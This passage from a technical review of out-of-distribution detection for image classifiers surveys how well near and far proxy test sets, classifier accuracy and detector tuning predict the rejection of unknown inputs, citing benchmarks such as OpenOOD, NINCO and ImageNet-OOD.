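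In their other example, a detector that used the distance to the nearest training point had an AUROC of only 32.5%, because stray training points lay near the unknowns. Using the average distance to the closest class raised the AUROC to 100%, but averaging over both classes, which lie on either side of the unknowns, gave 0%. So even the advice to use a distance detector for far unknowns and softmax for near ones would be too simple.

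*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proved that rising confidence is a general property of ReLU networks, a common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

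Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Eventually $\alpha x$ stays within one region, where the logit of class $c$ is

$$f_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_c^{\top} x + b_c$$

for some fixed $v_c$ and $b_c$. Unless two classes tie for the largest value of $v_c^{\top} x$, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The theorem states that, if no region has the same $v_c$ for two classes, then for almost every $x$

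$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

However, the limit doesn't specify how large $\alpha$ must be. Pixel values have a fixed range, so we can't scale a photograph indefinitely, and the network's confidence may still be modest at the edge of that range. The theorem shows that distance alone doesn't guarantee rejection by a softmax detector, but experiments are needed to determine how often this matters for images.

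### Are distant unknowns easier on average?

They usually are. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50. All 56 had learned the ImageNet classes, but with different training methods. The eight test sets formed four groups:

| Group | Test sets |
|---|---|
| Near | SSB-hard, NINCO |
| Far | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
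| Extreme | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
| Synthetic | NINCO's unit tests |

Bitterwolf and colleagues released NINCO with "unit tests", which are artificial images that test for specific weaknesses, such as failing to reject the output of a faulty sensor. These tests would be largely unnecessary if good results on NINCO's photographs guaranteed good results on the artificial images.

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The test set's group (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34% of the variation, more than any other factor, and the near group was the hardest. Part of this result is circular, since OpenOOD sorted its ImageNet test sets into near and far by difficulty. The extreme and synthetic groups don't have that problem because they depend on how different the images look.

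But the results also varied more on the extreme and synthetic images than on the near ones. Most combinations of network and detector performed similarly poorly on near unknowns, while some did much better than others on digits and artificial images. A middling score on near unknowns is therefore a weak predictor of how a particular system will handle digits and artificial images.

Tajwar and colleagues' detailed results include cases where a distant dataset was harder to reject than a near one. The table shows the AUROC of two detectors, using networks trained on either all the usual training data or a tenth of it. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits.

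| Trained on | Unknowns | Softmax, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | Softmax, 10% of data | Mahalanobis, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 89.7% | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.3% | 76.0% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 75.3% | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7% | 88.1% | 55.8% | 82.3% |

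With all the training data, both detectors did better on house numbers than on CIFAR-100, the near dataset. But they did more than 12 points worse on portraits of faces than on CIFAR-100, even though most people would say that a portrait has less in common with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles than CIFAR-100's leopards and buses do.

With a tenth of the training data, softmax did worse on house numbers (SVHN) than on the near datasets. For the CIFAR-10 network, softmax's AUROC was 77.8% on CIFAR-100 and 60.5% on SVHN, while the Mahalanobis detector's was 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and 89.7% on SVHN. The known and unknown classes were the same as before, so the effect of distance also depends on the detector and the amount of training data. This matters in fields such as medicine, where developers often have few training examples.

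Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results in OpenOOD v1.5 are another exception. The softmax detector's average AUROC was 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far sets. OpenOOD grouped the sets by content, not by difficulty. The difference is small, but it goes against the assumption that a detector will score at least as well on far sets as on near ones.

### Do classifiers keep their order?

Galil and colleagues provide the most evidence on this question. They ranked 525 ImageNet classifiers at each of their eleven severity levels, using maximum softmax probability as the score throughout. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two levels put the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

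The last column of the table converts some of these correlations into the approximate share of model pairs ranked in the same order at both levels, assuming that the scores at the two levels follow a bivariate normal distribution. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50% of pairs.

| Severity levels compared | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.993 | 96% |
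| 0 and 5 | 0.846 | 83% |
| 9 and 10 | 0.812 | 81% |
| 0 and 9 | 0.690 | 75% |
| 5 and 10 | 0.576 | 70% |
| 0 and 10 | 0.376 | 63% |

Galil and colleagues conclude that a developer choosing a model usually needs to test it on only a few levels. This is reasonable for levels 0 to 8, where no correlation is below 0.787. The vision transformer ViT-L/32-384 came first at every level.

The hardest level, level 10, is much less informative. It is the worst predictor of results at the other levels, although a developer who fully trusted the near-to-far inference would test only there. A model that beats another at level 10 is only about 63% likely to also beat it on the easiest unknowns. Most models score close to chance at level 10, so small differences can change their order.

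Each model has its own set of hardest classes, so the correlations don't directly show what would happen with a fixed near test set such as NINCO. All eleven levels also consist of photographs from ImageNet-21k. Even level 0, which contains the classes a model rejects most easily, is different from handwritten digits or sensor noise. The study therefore supports using a model's rejection of moderately near photographs to predict its rejection of more distant ones, but it doesn't support predictions about inputs that aren't photographs.

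Some pairs of models can also switch rank predictably as the unknowns get harder. Galil and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 networks: one with ordinary training, one that also learned from unlabelled images, and a version of CLIP. CLIP was the best of the three up to level 6, with a clear lead at the lowest levels, and then fell behind. A developer who compared them only on hard unknowns would pass over CLIP, even though it handles easier ones best.

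The same happens with training methods. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k improved AUROC more than knowledge distillation did at levels 0 to 3, while distillation helped more at most of the higher levels. In knowledge distillation, a network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger, network. Both methods helped on average, so the choice between them depends on which unknowns matter more to the developer.

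The analysis of variance by Krumpl and colleagues extends the evidence to digits and synthetic images. Averaged over all 21 detectors, differences between the 56 networks accounted for 9.7% of the variation in AUROC. Changes in those differences from one group of test sets to another accounted for a further 3.4%. So a network that does well on one group tends to do well on the others, at least if its score is an average over many detectors. Some of the 3.4% may come from gaps between networks that widen without changing the networks' order.

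A real system uses one detector, however, and Galil and colleagues warn that their conclusion applies only if the confidence score stays the same.

### Do detectors keep their order?

Detectors' rankings change more often than classifiers' do. In the same analysis, stable differences between detectors accounted for 7.1% of the variation, and differences that changed with the group of test sets accounted for 5.3%. The part that depends on the kind of unknown is therefore about three-quarters as large as the stable part for detectors, compared with about a third for classifiers.

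In three cases that Tajwar and colleagues tested, a developer who chose between softmax and Mahalanobis on the near dataset would have picked the wrong detector for SVHN, a set of house numbers. When the CIFAR-100 network was trained on all the data, softmax beat Mahalanobis by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 but lost by 7.4 on SVHN. With a tenth of the data, softmax won by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and lost by 26.5 on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 network trained on a tenth of its data gave a similar reversal.

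The total count of wins obscures this pattern and makes Mahalanobis look like a safe choice. Without any tuning on unknowns, it beat softmax on 14 of the 16 pairs of datasets, but both losses were on near unknowns. They came from the CIFAR-100 network when the unknowns were CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have almost the same classes as each other. Six of the wins came from a network trained on SVHN, for which all the unknowns were photographs of other things, and none of those six was larger than 1.2 points.

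The count also depends on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the data, Mahalanobis beat softmax on only seven of the 16 pairs, and ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13, up from four with the full data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline of Mahalanobis to its covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate well. They also tested a simpler distance detector that doesn't use this matrix, and it beat Mahalanobis on ten of the 16 pairs in the low-data setting.

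The ranking of detectors can change with severity even when all the unknowns are photographs from one collection. Galil and colleagues recomputed the severity levels for each detector, so that none was tested on classes chosen to be hard for another. With ViT-L/32-384, replacing softmax with ODIN improved AUROC by only 0.4% at level 0 but by 9% at level 10. For some other networks, ODIN became less useful as severity rose, and for some it made detection worse.

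Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times (30 in this study) with random parts switched off and measures the uncertainty of the averaged predictions. It tended to show the opposite pattern, improving on softmax most at the low severity levels, so a developer who tested only on hard unknowns would underestimate its value.

Near tests may also hide how well a detector suits a network. Krumpl and colleagues found that the pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, beyond the average quality of either one. When they left out the near test sets, that share rose to 33%. Much of the pairing's effect disappears when every system struggles with the same difficult images. A developer who sees similar near scores from several detectors may therefore conclude that the choice is unimportant, although it makes a large difference on other inputs.

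Several leading detectors suit only some networks. SCALE and ReAct, which adjust a network's internal activations before computing a score, performed best or almost best with the original ResNet-50 training method. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the designers of these detectors developed them on networks of this kind. SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21. The detector based on Gram matrices had an average rank of 6.54 but was more consistent. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the original one.

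Some detectors do well on both near and far sets. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) trains a network so that, for each class it predicts, the logits of the other classes tend to follow a fixed order. The detector gives a low score to inputs that break this order. In a comparison with 34 existing methods on OpenOOD, it ranked second on the near sets and third on the far sets, averaged over three training datasets.

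This shows that a single detector can keep its ranking, but it isn't strong evidence about detectors in general. Researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it performs well on every part of a benchmark, and an average over several datasets can hide a failure on one of them.

### Does success on distant unknowns predict success on near ones?

Rank correlation is symmetric, so if the ranking of models at level 10 poorly predicts their ranking at level 0, the reverse prediction is equally poor. Direction matters more for absolute performance, and a good score on distant unknowns is very weak evidence about performance on near ones.

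In an extreme example from OpenOOD v1.5, a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 98.2% on MNIST and 43.9% on CIFAR-10. It almost perfectly separated CIFAR-100's colour photographs from MNIST's white digits on a black background, but it did worse than chance on CIFAR-10, whose images are also small colour photographs.

The Gram matrix detector in Winkens and colleagues' comparison is a milder case. It beat softmax on SVHN but lost to it on CIFAR-100. In Tajwar and colleagues' low-data tests, the simple Mahalanobis detector also did far better on SVHN house numbers than on near unknowns, for both CIFAR networks.

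A distant input usually differs from the training data in many ways, and a detector can reject it by responding to any of them. A near input may differ only in the parts that define its class, such as the shape of an animal's head, so to reject it, a detector needs a score that responds to those parts. A detector can reject MNIST without such a score.

A bad result on distant unknowns is more useful than a good one. If a detector accepts many digits or artificial images, it has a fault that the developer needs to fix, however well it rejects near unknowns. Tests like NINCO's unit tests are therefore worth running, even though passing them proves little about new classes.

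### Is ordinary accuracy a better guide?

If one proxy doesn't reliably predict another, developers might try accuracy on the known classes as a predictor, since it requires no unknowns and they already measure it. In 2021, Vaze and colleagues found strong correlations between this accuracy and AUROC, especially on the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

Galil and colleagues found a similar relationship in 2023. Across their 525 models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.65 with AUROC averaged over the severity levels, and between 0.60 and 0.73 with AUROC at each of levels 0 to 8. Accuracy therefore predicted the ranking on the easiest unknowns better than a test on the hardest ones, which had a correlation of 0.376 with that ranking. A test at level 5 predicted it better than either, with a correlation of 0.846.

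However, developers usually choose among good classifiers, and among the most accurate 20% of the models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC on unknowns was only 0.34 to 0.43. In this group, AUROC on unknowns correlated more strongly (0.54 to 0.77) with the probability that a network is more confident about a known image it classifies correctly than about one it gets wrong. Like accuracy, this probability can be measured with only labelled images of the known classes.

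These 525 models differ in architecture, size and training data as well as accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that raising a given network's accuracy will help it reject unknowns. In an earlier experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for between 50 and 500 passes through the data. Accuracy kept improving, but AUROC on SVHN began to fall after 200 passes. AUROC also varied much more than accuracy between repeated runs, and there were only three runs of each length.

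Krumpl and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly by keeping the architecture and the training dataset fixed. They found that AUROC rises with accuracy and then falls. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 for networks up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, −0.08 for networks above it, and 0.04 over the full range. The table shows six of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all the detectors and test sets.

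| Training method | Accuracy on known classes | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training (images altered to mislead the network) | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Images repainted in artistic styles | 60.2% | 84.7% |
| AugMix (blends of several distorted versions of an image) | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix (patches of one image pasted into another) | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| A2 recipe from the timm library | 79.9% | 86.7% |
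| Second recipe from the TorchVision library | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The network trained on repainted images misclassifies about 40% of known images, but its average AUROC is ten points higher than the most accurate network's. The A2 recipe shows that high accuracy doesn't have to come with such a large drop in AUROC.

The nine networks with accuracy above 79% have a mean AUROC of 82.0%, compared with 86.9% for the 15 networks between 76.3% and 78%. The correlation is only −0.08, probably because it pools individual results, which vary much more with the detector and the test set. AUROC rose and then fell with accuracy in the near, far, extreme and synthetic groups alike, so accuracy is an unreliable guide to AUROC at every distance.

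This explains some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Vaze and colleagues and Galil and colleagues compared many architectures using a few simple detectors, and larger networks may be better at both classifying images and rejecting unknowns. A 2024 paper by Wang, Vaze and Han, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, reported a negative correlation on large datasets. Krumpl and colleagues argue that it missed the rise at lower accuracies because it covered a narrow set of highly optimised models. Their own main results come from ResNet-50 alone, although a smaller check with vision transformers supported them.

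The rising part of the curve has a partial explanation in how softmax treats its own mistakes. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{right}}$ the AUROC when the known images are only those it classifies correctly, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC when they are only those it gets wrong. The overall AUROC is then

$$A = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1 - a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Krumpl and colleagues report 90.7% for $A_{\text{right}}$ and 67.7% for $A_{\text{wrong}}$ with the softmax detector. The detector tends to give misclassified images low confidence, which makes them look like unknowns. A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer images, so it gets a higher AUROC even if its scores for unknown images don't change.

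The effect is small, though. With these values, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would increase the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 86.3%. The Gram matrix detector's AUROC would not change, because it is 89.7% for both correctly and incorrectly classified images.

The way a training method changes the scores can easily outweigh a gain of one point. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp (which blends pairs of images and their labels), CutMix and the second TorchVision recipe squeeze a network's features together and narrow the range of its highest logits. The scores of known and unknown images then overlap more, even though the network classifies the known ones more accurately. Performance drops most for detectors that rely on logits or particular activation patterns, and is more stable for those that use distances or feature statistics.

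## What happens when a detector is tuned on the proxy?

Many detectors need examples of unknown inputs before testing, either to choose a setting or to train part of the system. Developers have often taken these examples from the same dataset they later use as the proxy test set. The detector then scores higher on that proxy, but some of the improvement may not carry over to any other unknowns.

### How unknown examples get into a detector

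The most limited way to tune a detector on the proxy is to use it only to choose one or two constants. Liang, Li and Srikant did this for ODIN, using images from the same OOD dataset they tested on.

The 2018 Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues uses more unknown data. It computes a score $S_l(x)$ at each of several network layers and adds them up with one weight per layer:

$$S(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l\, S_l(x)$$

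The weights $\alpha_l$ come from a regression on known and unknown images. Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that the detector therefore has a separate set of weights for each OOD dataset. Other researchers combine the scores of several complete detectors and fit that combination similarly.

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. During training, the network also receives auxiliary images from outside its classes and learns to spread its probability evenly over all $K$ classes for them. For each auxiliary image $x'$, the training loss includes a penalty proportional to

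$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_c(x')}$$

where $p_c(x')$ is the probability of class $c$. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a penalty of 1.85. If every class gets 0.1, the penalty is zero. After this training, the maximum softmax probability should be low for unknown images, provided that they resemble the auxiliary ones closely enough.

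In 2024, Zhang and colleagues listed tuning or training on the test's own OOD data as a common error in the field. They named ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector among the methods whose settings came from test data. OpenOOD v1.5 includes separate tuning images to prevent this.

### Why fresh images from the same dataset are not enough

A common safeguard is to split the OOD dataset, tune the detector on one half and test it on the other. This rules out memorisation of individual images, but the detector could still have learned to recognise the dataset.

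Suppose a developer tunes a CIFAR-10 detector on half of the house-number images in SVHN. Nearly all of them have a large digit in the middle, so a rule that rejects images with a central digit would work well on both halves of SVHN. But it wouldn't reject a photograph of a forest, and testing on the other half of SVHN wouldn't reveal this.

### The three-dataset protocol

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a test that can. Their protocol, OD-test, uses three datasets:

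1. Train the classifier on the first dataset, which defines the known inputs.
2. Tune the detector, including its threshold, to separate the first dataset from the second.
3. Measure how accurately the tuned detector separates new images of the first dataset from a third dataset, which had no part in the tuning.

They repeated this for all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets and compared the results with ordinary tests on 46 pairs. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

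The clearest failure was a neural network trained directly to tell the first dataset from the second. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third dataset was 68%. A ranking based on pairs of datasets would have put it at or near the top. In general, the methods most able to adapt to the second dataset lost the most accuracy on the third.

ODIN was the best published method at the time, and it kept its lead on the larger and more varied images, where the methods' accuracy was only 60% to 78%. One of the simplest detectors, which uses the distance to the nearest training image in raw pixels, scored higher on average than both a softmax threshold and an ensemble of five networks. It did so with two datasets as well as three, so the third dataset doesn't explain the result. The more likely reason is that Shafaei and colleagues tried many more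 pairs than earlier papers had. On the larger images, the pixel detector fell towards chance.

These accuracy figures don't distinguish between two problems. A detector may rank the third dataset's images badly against the known ones, or it may rank them well but have a misplaced threshold because the developer set it using the second dataset. A developer who sets the threshold on known images alone avoids the second problem, so the 68% may overstate the harm for such a system.

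### Measuring how much of the improvement survives

Lee and Kang's 2026 study uses AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and compares two ways of tuning on exactly the same test images. They divide the known images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. Let $R_t(X)$ be the AUROC that a detector reaches on $B$ and $t_b$ after they tune it on the images $X$, and let $O_t$ be the first halves of all the OOD datasets except $t$. The within-dataset score is

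$$w(t) = R_t(A \cup t_a)$$

and the held-out-dataset score is

$$h(t) = R_t(A \cup O_t)$$

To calculate $w$ for NINCO, for example, Lee and Kang tune on half of NINCO and test on the other half. To calculate $h$, they tune on halves of all the other OOD datasets but keep the same test half of NINCO. They call the average of $w(t) - h(t)$ over the datasets the inflation. Both scores use the same test images, so a difference in difficulty between test sets can't cause the inflation.

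They ran the comparison with five OOD datasets on 11 public ImageNet models, and with six OOD datasets on six architectures that they trained three times each on CIFAR-100.

They also needed a good detector with nothing to tune, so that they could tell whether tuning had helped at all. Their detector, VarRatio, uses the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c(x)$ from an input to each class:

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

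High scores indicate unknown inputs. A known image is usually close to one class and far from the others, so its distances have a small minimum and a large variance. With three classes, distances of 2, 20 and 20 give a score of −3.6, while distances of 12, 14 and 16 give 1.5.

The table compares VarRatio with increasingly flexible detectors. The "13 summaries" are quantities such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two highest logits. All figures are average AUROC in percent.

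| What the developer tunes | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| A linear fit on 13 summaries | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| A neural network on 13 summaries | 93.4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| A linear fit on all the features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |
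| A neural network on all the features | 99.1 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 74.5 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on the features beats VarRatio by 9.8 points in the within-dataset scores, but by only 2.5 points when the test dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, it scores 13.7 points higher than VarRatio within the dataset but 6.1 points lower on a new one. A developer who saw only the within-dataset scores for CIFAR-100 would replace VarRatio, which needs no tuning, with a worse detector.

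Tuning can still help, as the linear fit on the features beat VarRatio on all 11 ImageNet models even when the dataset was held out. But the fit's within-dataset score greatly understated how many unknowns the system would accept. Its FPR@95 was 5.0% within datasets and 35.3% on held-out ones. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 26.2% to 79.8%, which was worse than VarRatio's 72.7%.

The drop in AUROC on ImageNet also varied with the test dataset. The linear fit lost 15.1 points on SSB-hard and 2.8 on OpenImage-O, so the within-dataset score was least reliable for SSB-hard, one of the two near sets.

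Lee and Kang fitted their own detectors and didn't repeat the original ODIN or Mahalanobis experiments. Both methods tune far fewer parameters than a fit on all the features, so tuning probably improved their published results by less than the largest gaps in the table suggest.

### Why class identity matters more than the number of parameters

Lee and Kang tested whether the gap comes from ordinary overfitting, in which a detector with more parameters adapts too closely to its tuning data. On ImageNet, they kept the 13 summaries as the input and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The gap grew only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the held-out score fell slightly, from 90.2% to 89.8%.

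They then kept 13 parameters but replaced the 13 summaries with 13 random directions in the network's feature space. The gap was 10.9 points on ImageNet and 20.4 on CIFAR-100. The important difference is that directions in the feature space, unlike any of the summaries, can record *which* class an input is close to.

A second experiment isolates this property more cleanly. A classifier of cats, dogs and trucks might give one image distances of 3, 9 and 20 to these classes, and another image distances of 20, 3 and 9. Once sorted, both lists are 3, 9, 20. A detector that uses the sorted lists can learn that unknown images are fairly far from every class, but not that they tend to be close to "dog".

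Lee and Kang fitted the same kind of linear detector to sorted and unsorted distances. Both inputs contained the same values, and both detectors had the same number of parameters.

| Input | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 92.1 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 80.0 |
| Unsorted distances | 98.4 | 90.1 | 93.0 | 76.1 |

The gap was larger with unsorted distances for all 17 models. To see why, suppose house-number images are close to CIFAR-100's "clock" class. A detector with unsorted distances can use closeness to "clock" as a sign that an image is unknown. This catches more house numbers but doesn't help with forests, which may be close to a different class.

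A detector with a larger gap can still be the better one. On ImageNet, the unsorted version had the higher held-out score, so knowing which class an input is near can be useful for new datasets too. But this ordering reversed when Lee and Kang fixed the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) instead of choosing it from the tuning data. The difference in gap size remained under both choices.

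For a linear detector, the gap also has a simple geometric description. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average known input to the average input of OOD dataset $t$, measured relative to how much the data vary in each direction. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. A detector tuned on $t$ can use the direction of $\Delta_t$ itself, while a detector tuned on the other datasets has to use their average direction. The difference in how far apart they put the known and unknown scores, in standard deviations, is

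$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\, (1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose the displacement has length 2, which gives a within-dataset AUROC of 92.1%. The held-out AUROC is then 89.8% if the cosine is 0.9, but only 71.4% if it is 0.4. Lee and Kang measured similar average cosines on ImageNet, 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. The OOD datasets therefore differ from the known data in much more similar ways when the detector can't tell the classes apart than when it can.

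Across 274 combinations of model and input, this formula ranked the measured gaps almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.973. It predicted their size less accurately, with measured gaps ranging from three-quarters to five-thirds of the predicted ones. A developer can use the formula to predict how a fit will behave across the OOD datasets at hand. It can't give the gap for the target population, because that requires $\Delta_t$ for inputs nobody has collected.

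Tuning on more datasets reduces the problem. With unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, the average held-out AUROC was 67.0% after tuning on one other dataset and 76.1% after tuning on five. It was still rising at five datasets but remained below VarRatio's 80.8%. Shafaei and colleagues had similarly recommended tuning on the widest available variety of unknowns.

### When tuning one constant is safe

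Lee and Kang found one case with no inflation. They took a detector with a single constant $\alpha$, which sets how much weight the variance of the class distances receives:

$$S(x) = \min_c d_c(x) - \alpha\, \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

When they chose $\alpha$ separately for each test dataset, using half of its images, the gap was 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. When they chose it once, on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset, the average gap was −0.02 on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, and no single ImageNet model had a gap larger than 0.28 points in either direction.

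This supports the way many researchers now tune their detectors, but it has limits. The designated datasets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, also appear in the test, so one of the five ImageNet results and one of the six CIFAR-100 results are within-dataset scores. OpenOOD v1.5 keeps the validation classes separate from the test classes, but a more flexible detector could still learn other features that the two sets of images share.

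The tuned detector also performed about as well as VarRatio, which has no constant to tune, so there was little improvement to inflate. The tuned detector reached 89.4% on ImageNet and 80.7% on CIFAR-100, while VarRatio reached 89.1% and 80.8%. The experiment shows that choosing this constant on a validation dataset does no harm on average, but it doesn't establish the same for detectors with several settings, such as ODIN.

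A constant chosen for one network may not suit another. Two ResNet-50 models trained with different recipes had best values of 0.076 and 0.007 for the constant on OpenImage-O. Lee and Kang attribute most of this difference to scale, because the ratio between the variance and the nearest distance was about 24 in the first network and 1,650 in the second. When they adjusted a published constant to account for this ratio, it gave better results than plain nearest-class distance for all 11 ImageNet models.

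Developers could tune a detector without OOD data by using classes withheld from the training set. On CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang tried one such method, which retrains the classifier on subsets of its classes. It did worse than VarRatio, and the constant it selected varied about tenfold depending on which classes they withheld.

### How far outlier exposure carries

Outlier exposure looks excellent on small benchmarks. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with 300,000 random images as auxiliary data. With the softmax score, its average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 98.6%, compared with 93.4% after ordinary training. The auxiliary images didn't come from the test datasets, so the gain isn't due to the simple leak that affected the early detectors.

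The advantage disappeared on larger tests. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with auxiliary images from either Places, a scene dataset, or YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr photographs. They used the maximum logit as the score. The table shows AUROC on the hard half of four benchmarks, in which the unknown classes are similar to the known ones.

| Known classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure, Places | Outlier exposure, YFCC15M |
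|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Bird species | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Car models | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft models | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

Outlier exposure helped in only one of these eight comparisons, and by half a point. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the auxiliary and test images. They measured it as the average distance in feature space from each unknown test image to its nearest neighbours among the auxiliary images. AUROC fell as this distance grew, on both the small and large benchmarks.

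A larger auxiliary dataset can't make up for a poor match. Replacing the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M did not improve the results in the small CIFAR-10 tests. A broad collection may also contain the known classes. If it does, outlier exposure trains the network to give low confidence to images it should accept, which could explain part of the harm from YFCC15M.

Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure under stricter conditions, with auxiliary classes that never appear in the test. The table shows their reported AUROC for outlier exposure and for the maximum softmax probability after ordinary training.

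| Trained on | Unknowns | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 94.8% | +6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.0% | +5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 88.3% | +8.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.4% | +3.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 84.8% | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 89.0% | −1.1 |

Outlier exposure reportedly helps mainly when the test unknowns resemble the auxiliary images. For the CIFAR networks, the auxiliary images and one of the two near test sets, Tiny ImageNet, both come from ImageNet. The gain on near unknowns may therefore partly reflect this shared source, even though the classes are new.

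Some of the benefit carried over to dissimilar datasets. Both CIFAR networks improved on digits, textures and scenes, although other methods did better on these without auxiliary images. On CIFAR-100, a network also trained to predict image rotation reached 88.4% on the far sets, seven points more than outlier exposure.

The small effect on ImageNet-200 may have a different cause. Its auxiliary images are the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1k, which come from the same source as the known images. The network can't separate the two groups by general appearance and has to rely on their classes, which is harder. The far test sets differ from the known images in ways that the auxiliary images don't.

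Zhang and colleagues provide no auxiliary images for the full ImageNet-1k. They found it hard to collect any that didn't overlap with the test classes, and in 2024 they knew of no method using such images that had succeeded at that scale.

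## Do proxy tests measure the recognition of new classes or something else?

A detector may respond to where an image came from instead of what it shows, even if nobody has tuned it on a proxy. If the test images of unknown classes for a classifier of dog and cat photographs are all pencil sketches of foxes, a detector that rejects every sketch scores as well as one that rejects every fox.

Telling the two detectors apart requires separate tests of semantic shift, with photographs of new classes, and covariate shift, with altered images of known classes.

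### Keeping the source the same

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) collects unknowns that differ from ImageNet-1k in class but as little as possible in other ways. Its 31,807 images, in 637 classes, all come from ImageNet-21k, whose makers gathered images the same way as for ImageNet-1k.

Yang and colleagues first removed the ImageNet-1k classes and their broader and narrower relatives. They then removed everything under "organism", because WordNet classifies living things inconsistently. For example, the "herbivore" class includes pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't connect the two.

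Another rule deals with uncertainty about how broad a category the classifier has learned. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as an unfamiliar example of a known category. The rule therefore replaces each ImageNet-1k class with the broadest category that still separates it from the other classes, and uses these categories to decide what to exclude.

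They spent 20 hours choosing by hand from the remaining classes and another six hours checking for mislabelled images. This step dealt with pairs such as viola and violin, which people can't reliably tell apart in a photograph.

The set contains no animals or plants, so it can't test whether a classifier trained on weasels rejects a tayra. It tests the classifier on classes that are clearly new but photographed in a familiar way.

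### How detectors respond to each kind of shift

For covariate shift, Yang and colleagues used three existing datasets of known classes. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with added blur, noise and other damage.

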